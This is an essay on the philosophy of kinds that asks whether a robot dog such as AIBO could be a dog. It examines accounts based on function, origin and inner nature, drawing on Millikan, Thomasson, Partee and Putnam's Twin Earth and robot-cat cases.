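# Can a robotic dog be a dog? Function, origin and inner nature in what robots are and how they should be treated

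## The question and the terms it needs

A robot dog is a machine made to resemble a dog in its look, behaviour or use. The best-known early one is AIBO, a small plastic walking robot from the Japanese company Sony. The philosopher Sparrow (2002) describes it in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, drawing mostly on Sony's promotional pages. AIBO had sight, hearing, touch and a sense of balance. It could walk, shake hands, chase a ball and dance. Its programming included four drives (movement, fear, recharge and search) and six states that Sony presented as emotions, which it expressed by wagging its tail or changing the colour and shape of its eyes. The model on sale when Sparrow wrote recognised up to 50 spoken commands. AIBO also developed from infant to adult in stages, at a pace that depended on how much its owner played with it. Owners could instead buy a memory card that made it an adult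 at once.

By then some 90,000 people had bought an AIBO, and Sparrow counted at least 13 other sorts of robot pet on the market. Sony insisted that AIBO was a companion "with real emotions and instincts", not a toy. Sparrow suspected that most buyers thought they were getting a cool gadget. He strongly objected to giving such machines to lonely old people, because he thought anyone who drew much comfort from one would have to be deluding themselves about what it was. Sony and Sparrow disagreed about what AIBO was, but both thought the answer mattered for the place it should have in someone's life.

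Two questions are easy to confuse here. The question of classification is whether a robot dog is a dog, or whether a much better one could be. The question of treatment is whether it would be wrong to kick it, or to throw it away when a newer model comes out. Whether or not a robot dog is a dog, we need a further argument to show whether we owe it what we owe a dog. A cat is not a dog, but kicking a cat is wrong for much the same reason as kicking a dog. A dead dog is still a dog in ordinary speech, but nothing anyone does can hurt it any more.

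### The terms

An artefact is a thing that someone made intentionally, usually for some purpose. An artefact kind groups things by what people make or use them for. Chairs, for example, vary in material and shape, but they are all chairs because they are for sitting on. A natural kind groups its members by features of the world rather than by our purposes. Gold is the standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons regardless of what people use gold for. Some philosophers expect the members of a natural kind to share an essence, while others require only a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, and expect borderline cases. Whether species are natural kinds is more disputed than whether gold is one, and dogs are a difficult case either way, because people bred many of them for particular work.

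AIBO is certainly an artefact. That rules out its being a dog only if no artefact could be a dog, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

The function of a thing is what it is for, as a kettle is for boiling water. Accounts differ on what determines a function. If someone plants geraniums in an old kettle, it is still for boiling water according to accounts based on the maker's intention, but it is for holding plants according to accounts based on present use. "Purpose" is narrower and means the function that a maker or owner intends.

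Origin is how a thing came to exist, including its ancestry or manufacture. Two coins can be physically identical but differ in origin because a mint made one and a forger made the other. Inner nature is what a thing consists of and how its insides are organised, whatever its history or use. A gold ring and a gilded brass one look alike but differ in inner nature because they are made of different metals.

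A being has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog, and perhaps the neighbour too, whereas scratching the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. The obvious explanation is that the dog is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain.

### An argument for yes and an argument for no

Somebody who thinks that a robot dog could be a dog, with a dog's claims on us, can reason as follows:

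1. What a thing is for settles what kind of thing it is.
2. A robot dog can be for what a dog is for.
3. So a robot dog can be a dog.
4. We owe the same treatment to things of the same kind.
5. So we can owe a robot dog what we owe a dog.

The first conclusion follows only if we read the opening premise strongly, as saying that having the same function is enough for being of the same kind. A weaker premise, such as that nothing is a chair unless it is for sitting on, can rule things out of a kind but can't show that anything belongs to it. The strong reading gives odd results when we describe functions loosely. A guide dog and a white cane both help a blind person get about, but a cane is not a dog. The natural reply is that a guide dog does far more than a cane, and that we should describe its function in enough detail to include all of that. This seems right, but the more detailed the description,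 the less likely it is that a machine meets it, until having the function of a dog means almost the same as being a dog.

It is also not obvious that a dog is for anything, since a stray with no job is as much a dog as a working sheepdog.

The conclusion is only that a robotic dog can be a dog, which doesn't imply that AIBO is one. Someone could accept all five steps and still think that a machine with 50 voice commands does far less for people than dogs do.

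The premise about equal treatment is false if taken literally, since nobody thinks we should treat a puppy, a guide dog and a dog with rabies alike. A more charitable version is that we owe every dog whatever we owe a dog simply for being a dog. But for the argument to work, "kind" must then mean the same thing in both halves, and we can't assume that it does.

The opening premise classifies things by function. If kicking a dog is wrong because the dog feels it, then a machine that counts as a dog by function alone might lack the feature that matters, the ability to feel. One could therefore accept that a robot dog can be a dog without accepting that it should be treated like one.

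The opposing argument is based on the robot dog's origin and material. The robot was built in a factory from plastic, metal and circuits, whereas a dog is an animal with a dog's body and dogs for parents. So the robot is not a dog, however well it fetches, and we therefore do not owe it what we owe a dog.

This treats two objections as one, the first to the robot's origin and the second to its inner nature. Suppose a laboratory built an animal cell by cell, and no vet could tell it from a spaniel. It would have a dog's inner nature without a dog's origin. Being manufactured doesn't always stop something from being the real thing, as synthetic diamonds suggest.

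The last step of the opposing argument is weak because it assumes that we owe a dog's treatment only to dogs, and the example of the cat has already shown what is wrong with that. A more careful opponent would leave out the question of kinds and claim that nothing made of plastic and circuits can feel pain. That may be true, but it is a claim about sentience and needs its own defence.

### Why the name settles nothing

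Calling a robot dog an artificial dog doesn't settle whether it is a dog, because "artificial" has two senses. Artificial light is real light, whereas artificial flowers are only paper or silk made to look like flowers. People make both, so knowing that a robot dog is manufactured doesn't tell us which sense applies. The answer can also depend on the noun. An artificial sweetener, for example, is a real sweetener but isn't sugar. Similarly, AIBO might be a genuine companion without being a dog, if companionship requires no more than AIBO can provide.

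Like "artificial", the word "robot" doesn't settle the question. A robot lawnmower is a lawnmower because of what it does. Whether a robot dog is a dog depends on whether "dog" is also defined by function, and the two sides disagree about that.

Linguists have a more exact way to put this. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the usual classification of adjectives, where ‖N‖ stands for the set of things to which a noun N applies:

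- "Carnivorous" picks out an overlap: ‖carnivorous N‖ = ‖carnivorous‖ ∩ ‖N‖.
- "Skilful" picks out a part of the noun's set: ‖skilful N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but one who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist.
- "Alleged" licenses no inference either way, since an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer.
- "Counterfeit" excludes the noun: ‖counterfeit N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅. Linguists call such adjectives privative.

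"Robot" is not always privative, since a robot lawnmower is a lawnmower. We therefore can't conclude from the word alone that a robot dog is not a dog. But we also can't class "robot" with "skilful", which always leaves the noun true of the thing described, unless we have already decided that robot dogs are dogs.

Partee doubts that any adjective is privative. Speakers can ask "Is that gun real or fake?" about an object they have just called a gun, even though a fake gun seems not to be a gun. She explains this by saying that we widen the noun's meaning, so that next to "fake" or "real", "gun" covers fake guns as well as working ones. Without the adjective, the noun returns to its narrower meaning. If we didn't widen it, "real" would always be redundant. She also has evidence from Polish, where speakers can move some adjectives away from their nouns to the other end of the sentence. They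 can do this with the words for "large", "skilful" and "counterfeit", but not with those for "alleged" or "potential", which is surprising if "counterfeit" is the extreme case of an adjective that takes things out of the noun's set.

The same flexibility explains the phrase "stone lion". A stone lion is not a lion, though "lion" correctly describes its shape. Partee suggests that we try to read a phrase so that it applies to some things and not to others. No flesh-and-blood lion is made of stone, so we let "lion" mean a representation of a lion, so easily that we hardly notice. A parent with a picture book, for example, asks "Where's the doggy?" rather than "Where's the picture of the doggy?"

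Other semanticists explain these phrases differently. Del Pinal, in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, divides a noun's meaning into a part that determines what the noun applies to and a part that does not. On such a view, looking like a lion could be part of the meaning of "lion" even though not everything that looks like a lion is one. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, rejects both proposals and holds that a fake P is something that is not a P but is intended to resemble one. If Guerrini is right, someone who calls AIBO a fake dog is saying that it isn't a dog without giving a reason to think so.

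The word "real" can mislead in a similar way. In his lectures *Sense and Sensibilia*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that "real" needs a noun, and that we understand it in a given case by knowing what it is meant to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* lists "artificial", "fake", "synthetic" and "toy" among the opposites he had in mind. AIBO is a real robot, and the question is only whether it is a real dog. One of Austin's examples was the decoy duck, which is not a real duck. It is a poor precedent for the robot dog because both its function and its materials rule it out. A decoy is for luring ducks, which is not what a duck is for, and it is made of wood or plastic.

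Bennett (1966), in *‘Real’*, thought Austin had muddled several uses of the word "real", and one of the uses he separates bears on robot dogs. If someone points at a carved block of marble and asks "Is that a dog or a wolf?", "It is a dog" can be the correct answer, short for "It is a marble dog", although everyone knows that the thing is marble. Adding "real" rules out this shorthand. In this use, Bennett argues, the tests for being a real dog are exactly the tests for being a dog, so real dogs are not a special sort of dog.

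According to Sparrow, Sony apparently modelled the latest version of AIBO on a lion cub, which left owners some latitude to think of it as a cat. An owner who says "No, it's a dog" may be right about what the machine represents, but she hasn't said that it is a dog in the sense that a spaniel is. If she adds that it is a dog but not a real dog, then on Bennett's account she isn't retracting anything, because she was already using the shorthand.

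The argument concerns the literal use of the word "dog". Suppose a town allows two dogs per household. A family with two spaniels and an AIBO has not broken the rule, and hardly anyone would doubt that. But the case doesn't show why AIBO isn't counted, because it fails every criterion. It has the wrong insides and the wrong ancestry, and it does only a little of what a dog does. The hard case is a machine that did everything for a family that a dog does, but was made of plastic in a factory.

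## Does function make something the kind of thing it is?

The functional argument began with the premise that what a thing is for settles what kind of thing it is. People who find this plausible are mostly thinking of artefacts. As *Produced to Use* points out, most languages have many words like "screwdriver" and "paperclip" that describe artefacts by their function. The philosopher Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, gives the idea an exact form in order to argue against it. For every artefact kind K there is some function F such that, necessarily:

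x is a K if and only if x has F.

The strong reading that the robot dog argument needs is the half that runs from right to left.

Juvshik's counterexamples begin with art. An artist can make something and intend it to have no use. It is still an artefact and an artwork, so the formula fails for at least one artefact kind. This does little to weaken the robot dog argument, because its defender can restrict the premise to things people make for use. But then we need to know what gives a thing its function. A broken clock is a good test of any answer, since it can't tell the time and is still a clock.

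### What the maker meant to make

On the simplest account, an artefact's kind is determined by the function its designer originally intended it to have. The psychologists Kelemen and Carey (2007) hold this view. On this view, a broken clock is still a clock because its maker meant it to tell the time.

Chairs are a problem for the view that function makes something the kind of thing it is. A chair made purely for show is still a chair, even if its maker hopes that nobody ever sits on it. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, takes this example from the psychologist Paul Bloom and concludes that members of an artefact kind need not share an intended function. Experiments also point to this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, people call a thing a chair if it looks like one, even when they know that it was meant to be a plant stand.

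Bloom proposed in 1996 that a chair is whatever someone has successfully created with the intention that it be a chair. This definition replaces function with intention, but it needs some limit on what counts as success. Bloom imagined a madman who makes a small pile of dirt, expects people to sit on it happily, and announces that he has made a chair. Thomasson therefore requires the maker to have a substantive concept of the kind and to largely succeed in giving the object the features that concept calls for. If there were earlier makers, the concept must also largely match that of some of them. A potter whose cup has a gap in the base has made a bad cup, but if the clay flies off the wheel and hits the walls, she hasn't made a cup at all. A clock that never ran because of one faulty wheel is still a clock, though a bad one.

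Suppose an engineer sincerely intends to make a dog, not a model of one. Whether she succeeds depends on which features matter to being a dog. If they are fetching, barking and keeping people company, she may largely succeed. If they include having a dog's body or dogs for parents, she is in the same position as the man with the dirt. Her intention doesn't settle which features matter. Thomasson's condition wouldn't prove that she had made a dog either. It applies only to kinds whose members are necessarily all artefacts, and for everyday kinds Thomasson offers it as necessary but not sufficient for membership.

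### What people copied earlier ones for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases function on history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a thing's direct proper function is the effect that led to earlier things in its line being reproduced. People kept making clocks because earlier clocks told the time, so telling the time is what a clock is supposed to do. This explains why we call a stopped clock broken but don't say the same of a stone, which can't tell the time either.

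The first AIBO could not inherit a function from earlier AIBOs. For such cases, Millikan adds derived proper functions, which a new device gets from its maker's intention. A can opener with a completely new design is for opening cans, even if it fails to open any. Later AIBOs could also acquire a direct proper function. If Sony continued making them because earlier ones had kept their owners company, then they were for keeping people company in the same sense that clocks are for telling the time. So it seems possible for a robot dog to share a proper function with many pet dogs, as the argument's second premise claims.

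It is hard to say which function the robot would have. On Millikan's account, direct proper functions depend on past success, but some artefacts have never done what they are made to do. Craftsmen have made fertility talismans for generations, although the talismans do nothing for fertility. The philosopher Beth Preston calls such supposed functions phantom functions. Suppose people buy robot dogs for their affection, and the machines have none to give. Then giving affection is not their direct proper function, though comforting people who believe in the affection might be. That is uncomfortably close to Sparrow's complaint that the comfort depends on a delusion.

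Crawford Elder extends the copying idea from functions to kinds. On his view, a copied kind has a characteristic shape or make-up, a proper function and a proper setting, and a copying process keeps the three together. Cats pass on whiskers, for example, because whiskers help them get around in the dark, and people copy floor lamps from house to house for much the same reason. Although Elder gives artefacts and living things equal standing, his theory seems to make dogs and robot dogs two separate copied kinds, even if some of their functions overlap, because they are copied by different processes. Reproduction copies muscles, livers and noses from dog to dog, whereas a factory copies a plastic shell and a set of motors from robot to robot, and the designers took almost nothing from dogs except the outline.

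Millikan's account also shows that function can depend on origin. If an accident in a scrapyard assembled an exact duplicate of an AIBO, the duplicate would chase a ball as well as the original. But it would have no proper function, because nobody designed it and it had no predecessors that were copied for what they did. Lynne Rudder Baker, who ties artefacts to their makers' intentions, has a similar example in which a cosmic ray turns a sheet of scrap metal red with white lettering. On her view, the result is not a stop sign. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends a similar verdict and offers explanations of why accidental duplicates still seem to us to be artefacts.

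So someone who says "It doesn't matter where the robot came from, only what it is for" can't rely on Millikan or on the maker's intention. On both accounts, what a thing is for depends partly on where it came from.

### What it can do now

Robert Cummins explained a component's function by the causal role it plays in a system, without reference to its origin. Preston applies this account to artefacts alongside Millikan's proper functions. Plates are for holding food, but a plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer, and a stack of plates can press the water out of tofu. A broken clock that props a door open functions as a doorstop and no longer as a clock.

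Cummins was explaining functions, and we can't infer a thing's kind directly from its functions. Thomasson points out that if present capacities fixed an artefact's kind, a broken screwdriver would not be a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok would be the same kind of thing as a wok.

A robot can most easily share a dog's function if function is defined by present capacities. In a house where the dog barks at strangers and gets its owner out for a walk, a machine that did both would have the same causal role. But if that role made something a dog, a spaniel too old and deaf to do either would no longer be one. The same machine could also be a dog in one house but not next door, where nobody wanted it to bark or go out. So this account gives the most support to the second premise, that a robot can have a dog's function, but makes it hardest to believe the first, that function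 makes something a dog.

### Function together with a mechanism

The philosopher David Wiggins thinks that natural kinds are real kinds but artefact kinds are not. According to Carrara and Vermaas (2008), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, he holds that members of a real kind must share a "principle of activity", a law-like pattern in how they begin, continue and cease to exist. A dog has one because it grows, feeds itself, ages and dies. A bicycle can lie in pieces and still be the same bicycle when someone puts it back together. On this view, function is too coarse to pick out a real kind, because it groups things that work in quite different ways, such as pendulum clocks and quartz clocks.

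One answer is to add something to function. Carrara and Vermaas call the combination "function+", and the version they take from engineering has two additions:

- The operating principle is how the parts work together to achieve the purpose.
- The normal configuration is the shape and arrangement that engineers agree best embodies that principle.

Classifying clocks by configuration separates pendulum clocks from quartz ones. A pendulum clock with a broken tooth on one wheel still has nearly all of its normal configuration, so we can class it with other pendulum clocks. We still need one of the earlier accounts to explain why its function is to tell the time even though it can't.

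Under function+, a dog and a robot are different kinds of thing even if their functions are identical, because a dog moves by contracting muscles fuelled by food and a robot uses motors and a battery. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) presents function+ a little differently. In this version, function alone settles the kind, and the two additions help to settle whether things within that kind are the same. Aeroplanes and rockets are both flying artefacts, but they are not the same artefact because they fly by different principles. Similarly, a dog and a robot might both be household companions, but "companion" would then name the kind, and "dog" would name only one sort of companion.

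Ferrario also argues that function+ fits AI systems badly, including social robots. Their machine-learning models need retraining, which changes how the systems work and sometimes their physical parts. Few have a standard configuration. What counts as working correctly also varies with the setting. For example, a medical system may have to explain its predictions, while a spam filter needn't. Ferrario replaces the operating principle with trustworthiness, which means meeting commitments that designers specify in advance, such as accuracy above 90%. Two systems of a kind are then the same if they have the same technical function and commitments, and meet those commitments to a compatible degree.

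This could help an owner decide whether her robot dog is still the same one after an update. It doesn't help decide whether the robot is a dog, because nobody specifies commitments that a living dog must keep to remain the same dog.

The dispute over whether artefact kinds are real does little to settle whether a robotic dog is a dog. Thomasson thinks that screwdrivers can be a real kind even though the kind depends on human intentions. If she is right, robot dogs may be a real kind too, but that wouldn't make them dogs. *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds* quotes Wiggins as saying that the fundamental distinction is whether a thing has the right sort of principle of activity, not whether someone made it. A manufactured animal that grew and healed might therefore pass his test. AIBO would fail it, because it became an adult when its owner bought a memory card rather than by growing.

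Function+ avoids lumping different things together by also including how a thing works inside. A defender of function who adopts it therefore concedes something to those who think inner nature matters.

### Is a dog for anything?

All of this is about artefacts, but the argument depends on a claim about dogs. In *I Bark, Therefore I Am*, the writer O'Gieblyn describes living with a later AIBO she had on loan. When she mentioned it to a friend, he asked whether it was for security or surveillance. She found the obsession with usefulness strange, since "Nobody asks anyone what their dog or cat is 'for.'"

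This isn't quite true of working dogs. A farmer who buys a sheepdog knows what it is for, but if the puppy grows up to be afraid of sheep, it is a useless sheepdog and still fully a dog. O'Gieblyn's friend could ask his question about the robot because he assumed somebody had built it for a reason, and he wanted to know that reason before deciding what to make of it. We usually know that a dog is a dog before we ask whether it has a job.

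The stray with no job is a counterexample to accounts based on present use, but it is less decisive against Millikan's, because a stray might still have a function that it does nothing to fulfil, as a broken clock does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anthropologist Dan Sperber calls domesticated plants and animals biological artefacts and thinks their biological and cultural functions depend on each other. Seedless grapes seem to have lost the reproductive function of fruit, but people propagate the vines because they like eating the grapes. Perhaps people bred dogs for company or hunting, and the stray inherited those functions from its ancestors.

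Llamas are a better counterexample. Some farmers keep a llama to guard their sheep, and it can do the job of a guard dog without being a dog. Suppose farmers bred llamas for guarding over so many generations that guarding became their proper function in Millikan's full sense. The animals would still be llamas. Likewise, if farmers bred dogs for wool, they would have woolly dogs, not sheep. In both cases the animals can acquire a new function, with all the history Millikan requires, without becoming a different kind of animal.

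Breeding therefore doesn't turn "dog" into the name of an artefact kind. *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* argues that being an artefact and belonging to an artefact kind are independent. On this view, a natural kind can have artificial members, and an artefact kind can include living things whose offspring belong to the kind without being artefacts. If this is right, being made by people doesn't exclude AIBO from the kind that spaniels belong to. But anyone who claims that AIBO is a dog would still have to show that it meets the conditions for that kind, and the llama example suggests that function is not the condition that matters.

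### Guards, guides and hearts

Some words, such as "guard", "guide" and "companion", apply to a thing because of what it does. A guard can be a dog, a llama or a person. An animal can lose such a role and continue to exist, as when a guard dog retires and is no longer a guard but is still a dog.

"Guide dog" is harder to classify because it combines a role word with an animal word. As we use the phrase now, a robot probably couldn't be a guide dog without being a dog. The phrase behaves like Partee's example "skilful surgeon", since every guide dog is also a dog. A robot that led a blind person safely across town would be a guide doing a guide dog's work.

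However, a compound noun can apply to things that its main noun does not. A dumb waiter, for example, is a small lift for food, not a waiter. If robot guides became common, people might call them guide dogs out of habit. A rule that admitted guide dogs to restaurants might well apply to them, since its purpose is to let their owners in. A robot could then be a guide dog without being a dog, because "guide dog" would have become the name of a job. Calling the robot a guide dog would therefore not show that it is a dog.

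Words for organs seem more promising for the functional argument, because they apply to parts of animals and their meaning includes a function. Wiggins rejects functional kinds for artefacts but accepts partly functional ones for organs. Carrara and Vermaas report that, on his definition, a heart must be an organ of some definite physiological kind and must play a particular role in circulating the blood. They think he shouldn't treat organs and artefacts so differently, since taking functions as essences has similar consequences for both.

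An artificial heart is a heart on a purely functional definition, since it plays a heart's role in circulation. By Wiggins's definition it is probably not a heart, since it is doubtful whether a metal and plastic pump is an organ of any physiological kind. Usage is also divided, since we can say either that a surgeon replaced a patient's heart with a pump or that the pump is her new heart.

Even if an artificial heart is a heart, it doesn't follow that a robotic dog is a dog, because a dog isn't part of something in the way a heart is. Weber's *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* relies on an analysis in which attributing a function relates four things: an entity, its activity, a type of system and a goal state. These are easy to identify for a heart, which pumps blood in an animal's body and so helps the animal survive. For a whole dog, the system is less obvious. It might be a household,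 with the family's contentment as the goal, but the dog was already a dog before the family got it.

### Whether an imitation has a different function

A critic might attack the second premise more directly by arguing that a robot dog's function is to resemble a dog, which is not the function of any dog. The robot therefore doesn't have a dog's function, however closely it copies a dog's behaviour. On this view, calling the robot "a dog" is like calling Bennett's marble carving "a dog".

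Children's names for pictures and statues raise a similar issue. In *Intention and analogy in children's naming of pictorial representations*, Bloom and Markson asked three- and four-year-olds to describe pictures. They wanted to know whether a child who calls a statue of a clothespin "a clothespin" is going by shape alone or taking the shape as a sign of what somebody meant to represent. Either way, the name gives us no reason to think the statue is for holding washing on a line.

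The objection holds for a robot whose only purpose is to look like a dog, such as a film prop. But a thing can have several functions, and resemblance may be a means to another one. Imitation leather is meant to look like leather, but it is also meant for covering sofas, which is one of the functions of real leather. A robot dog may likewise resemble a dog in order to keep someone company. An engineer might even give a guide robot four legs because they are good on stairs, without caring whether it looks like a dog. So the second premise can be defended against the objection if we pick a function that some dogs have and a robot could share.

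The imitation leather covers the sofa perfectly well, but it is still not leather. A robot that shares a function with dogs belongs to the kinds defined by that function. It could be a real guard, a real guide and perhaps a real companion. It would be a dog on the same grounds only if "dog" were defined by function, as "guard" is. The word could change in that way, as "computer" did when it went from naming a job that people did to naming a machine. But then a guard llama would also be a dog, and a stray dog might not be.

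## Does inner nature make something a dog?

Imitation leather isn't leather because it is made of the wrong material. But some manufactured things are made of the right material. The philosopher John Haugeland compared simulated diamonds with synthetic ones. A simulated diamond, such as cubic zirconia, looks like a diamond but isn't one. A synthetic diamond is also manufactured, but it is a diamond because its carbon atoms have the same arrangement as those in a mined diamond. The arrangement matters as well as the material, since graphite is also carbon.

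The comparison suggests that what is inside a manufactured thing determines whether it is a dog or an imitation. AIBO, with its motors and battery, would then be like the cubic zirconia, and the animal that a laboratory built cell by cell would be like the synthetic diamond. This assumes that something inside dogs makes them dogs, as carbon in a certain arrangement makes a stone a diamond.

### Made things that belong to natural kinds

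The synthetic diamond fits the claim in *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* that being an artefact and belonging to an artefact kind are independent. The paper's author, the philosopher Ludger Jansen, accepts all four combinations:

| | It belongs to a natural kind | It belongs to an artefact kind |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody made it | a synthetic diamond | a kitchen chair |
| Nobody made it | a diamond from a mine | a seashell that traders use as money |

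Jansen's chapter in *Johanssonian Investigations* (2013) discusses two ways a thing can belong to an artefact kind although nobody made it. One is adoption, which would cover a shell that became money when people started to pay with it. The other is self-reproduction, as when biologists design a new yeast and its cells then multiply.

A robot dog belongs in the top row, but that doesn't determine its column. If "dog" names a natural kind, a robot could be a dog only if it had whatever makes spaniels and sheepdogs members of that kind.

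### How samples fix what a word applies to

In the early 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam put forward a theory of words like "gold", "water" and "tiger" that gives inner nature a large part in deciding what they apply to. Hacking thinks that they really had two very different theories, and one of the differences matters for dogs, but they had a common core. For "dog" it goes like this:

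1. People learn the word from samples, by meeting certain animals and hearing others call them dogs.
2. They use the word for anything of the same kind as most of those samples. "Most" allows for mistakes, such as a fox that somebody took for a dog in poor light.
3. What makes something the same kind is a nature that the samples share, and people can use the word for centuries before anyone finds out what that nature is.

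So, on this theory:

x is a dog if and only if x is of the same kind as most of the things from which people actually learned the word "dog".

The word "actually" restricts the samples to those in our world. We can describe an imaginary world in which people use "dog" for quite different creatures, but whether those creatures are dogs, in our sense of the word, depends on our samples. Kripke called a word "rigid" if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe.

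Ordinary speakers can refer to a kind without knowing the nature its members share, or even being able to recognise them. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because some people in his community could tell the two trees apart. Similarly, a child who can't tell a dog from a jackal isn't talking about jackals when she asks for a dog.

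Looks help us to recognise members of a kind but don't decide what belongs to it. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) retells Kripke's example of tigers, which most of us would describe as large, striped and four-legged. Suppose we found out that an optical illusion had fooled everyone, and that tigers had only three legs and no stripes. Kripke says that they would still be tigers. We would have been wrong about what tigers look like. Something can also look like a member of a kind without being one, as iron pyrites looks like gold.

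Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, describes natural kinds as classes we think important for explaining things, whose usual features are "held together" or even explained by deep-lying mechanisms. For example, we suppose that something inside lemons makes them both yellow and sour. If we think of dogs this way, a machine that barks and fetches has the features but not the mechanism that usually produces them.

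### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument for this theory is about water. McDowell retells it in *Externalism without Essentialism* before criticising it. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps isn't H₂O but has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water".

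In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth would know no modern chemistry and would think exactly the same thoughts about the stuff in their wells. Putnam argues that the Earth woman's word "water" would still apply only to H₂O, and her twin's only to XYZ. The difference comes from the samples they learned the word from, not from anything in their heads. If someone had handed the Earth woman a glass of XYZ, she would have called it water and been wrong, though nobody at the time could have corrected her.

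We can tell the same story about pets. Suppose the things people on Twin Earth call "dogs" are machines, and nobody there has ever opened one. An owner on Twin Earth who says "My dog is asleep" may be telling the truth in her language. A visitor from Earth who points at the same machine and says "That's a dog" has made a natural mistake.

McDowell thinks Putnam wasn't entitled to be so sure that XYZ isn't water. Putnam came to reject Kripke's talk of absolute possibility, and meant Twin Earth as something we might really discover. But chemists can derive water's density, viscosity and much else from its molecular make-up. If a quite different compound had all the same properties, modern chemistry would be badly wrong somewhere. We care about composition because it explains how a substance behaves, so this discovery would take away our reason for saying that XYZ isn't water. McDowell suspects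 we wouldn't know whether to call it water, and that there might be no fact about whether we should.

This objection has little force against an ordinary robot dog. A machine with motors can fetch a ball without breaking any law of biology or physics. It also doesn't match a dog in everything, since it needs charging and its scratches don't heal. But a machine that digested meat, healed and bred with dogs would challenge biology as XYZ would challenge chemistry. It would then be fair to wonder whether biologists had been right about which features of an animal's insides are important.

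### What counts as the same kind

On this theory, a dog is anything of the same kind as the samples, but being of the same kind need not mean having the same inner nature. Martí stresses in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that the relevant similarity to the samples could be in appearance or function. Putnam himself wrote that if the things we call water had only their surface features in common, those features would have decided what was water.

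A defender of function could therefore accept everything about samples and add that the samples of "dog" belong together because of what they are for. But they don't seem to share a function. They include strays with no job and sheepdogs that are afraid of sheep, and a guard llama protects livestock as some dogs do but isn't a dog. If something unites the samples, it is more likely to be the kind of animal they are.

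Putnam also allowed that a word can have looser senses beside its main one. He imagined an expedition to Mars that finds animals just like tigers except that their chemistry is based on silicon instead of carbon, and he said that whether they are tigers depends on the context. But he thought it "extremely deviant" to use "lemon" for anything with a lemon's outward features, even if an electron microscope showed it to be a machine. So he would probably have let an owner call her robot "the dog" around the house, much as one can call a plastic lemon "the lemon", without granting that it is a dog in the word's main sense.

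### If cats had been robots

In 1962 Putnam described a case that seems much more favourable to robot dogs. Suppose we found out that every cat there has ever been was a robot that somebody controlled from Mars. *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (Braisby, Franks and Hampton, 1996) quotes Putnam's answer: "not only will we still call them cats, they are cats". We would have been wrong about what cats are, just as we could be wrong about how many legs tigers have. Kripke held a similar view. The blog post *naming and necessity* (2004) quotes him as saying that our original concept of a cat is "that kind of thing", where we identify the kind by typical instances, so if the instances had turned out to be demons, cats would have been demons.

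The robots in Putnam's story are cats only because every sample of "cat" was a robot all along. In the real world the samples are animals, and vets have found hearts and livers inside them. A robot cat built tomorrow would not be of the same kind as those samples, so it would not be a cat. The same goes for dogs. Putnam's argument is about what we might discover in the things we already call dogs. It doesn't show that we could make another dog by building something that resembles one.

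In the world of Putnam's story, everyone has always kept robot cats from a Martian workshop. If a laboratory there grew a small, furry animal that purred and had flesh and blood inside, it would be an imitation cat by that world's standards, while a new robot from the same workshop would be a real one.

Followers of Kripke say that cats are necessarily animals, which can seem to contradict Putnam's claim that cats might turn out to be robots. The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) explains how both can be right. Putnam's claim can be about what our evidence leaves open, while the other is about what is possible for cats, given what they are. Before anyone had looked inside a cat, it could have been sensible to leave open that it was a machine, but it doesn't follow that a cat, being an animal, could have been a machine instead. However, as the dissertation also notes,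 we know that cats aren't robots, so it is hard to see how our evidence leaves open that they are.

### Whether there would have been no cats

Katz and Putnam disagreed about what to say if Putnam's story were true. In *Common Sense in Semantics*, Katz (1982) took the proper subject of semantics to be the senses of words as they strike us in ordinary use. If being an animal is part of the sense of "cat", then the Martian robots are not cats, and people in the story discover that there are no cats. Katz admitted that they might say "Cats have turned out to be robots", but he took this as a loose way of saying that the things they had been referring to as cats were robots. Putnam replied that one could explain away any sentence like that. He thought it would be odd for people in his story to say "There are no cats in the world". That would be natural if cats had been a mass hallucination, but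 the creatures in his story had existed all along.

Another American philosopher, Peter Unger, challenged the theory with variants of such stories, and small changes can indeed reverse our reactions. If the Martians had swapped our cats for robots only last year, hardly anybody would conclude that cats are robots. This particular variant is consistent with Putnam's theory, though. People learned the word "cat" from real animals over centuries, so his theory also implies that last year's replacements aren't cats.

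Canfield, whom Braisby and colleagues discuss, held that if tigers turned out not to be what we thought, we could say either that we had been wrong about tigers or that there were no tigers and the man-eaters of the jungle had been an illusion. Braisby and colleagues explain this by two readings of the word "tiger". On one reading, it refers to those particular creatures, which exist whatever they turn out to be. On the other, it refers to the striped, four-legged cats we took them for, which in that case don't exist. This seems more believable than saying that one of the two statements is wrong, and when psychologists put such stories to ordinary speakers, not all of them side with Putnam.

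The dispute matters less for robot dogs than it appears, because on either view a robot built today is not a dog. If Katz is right that being an animal is part of what "dog" means, no robot is a dog even in an imagined case. If Putnam is right, robots would have been dogs if the samples that fix what "dog" refers to had been robots, but they weren't.

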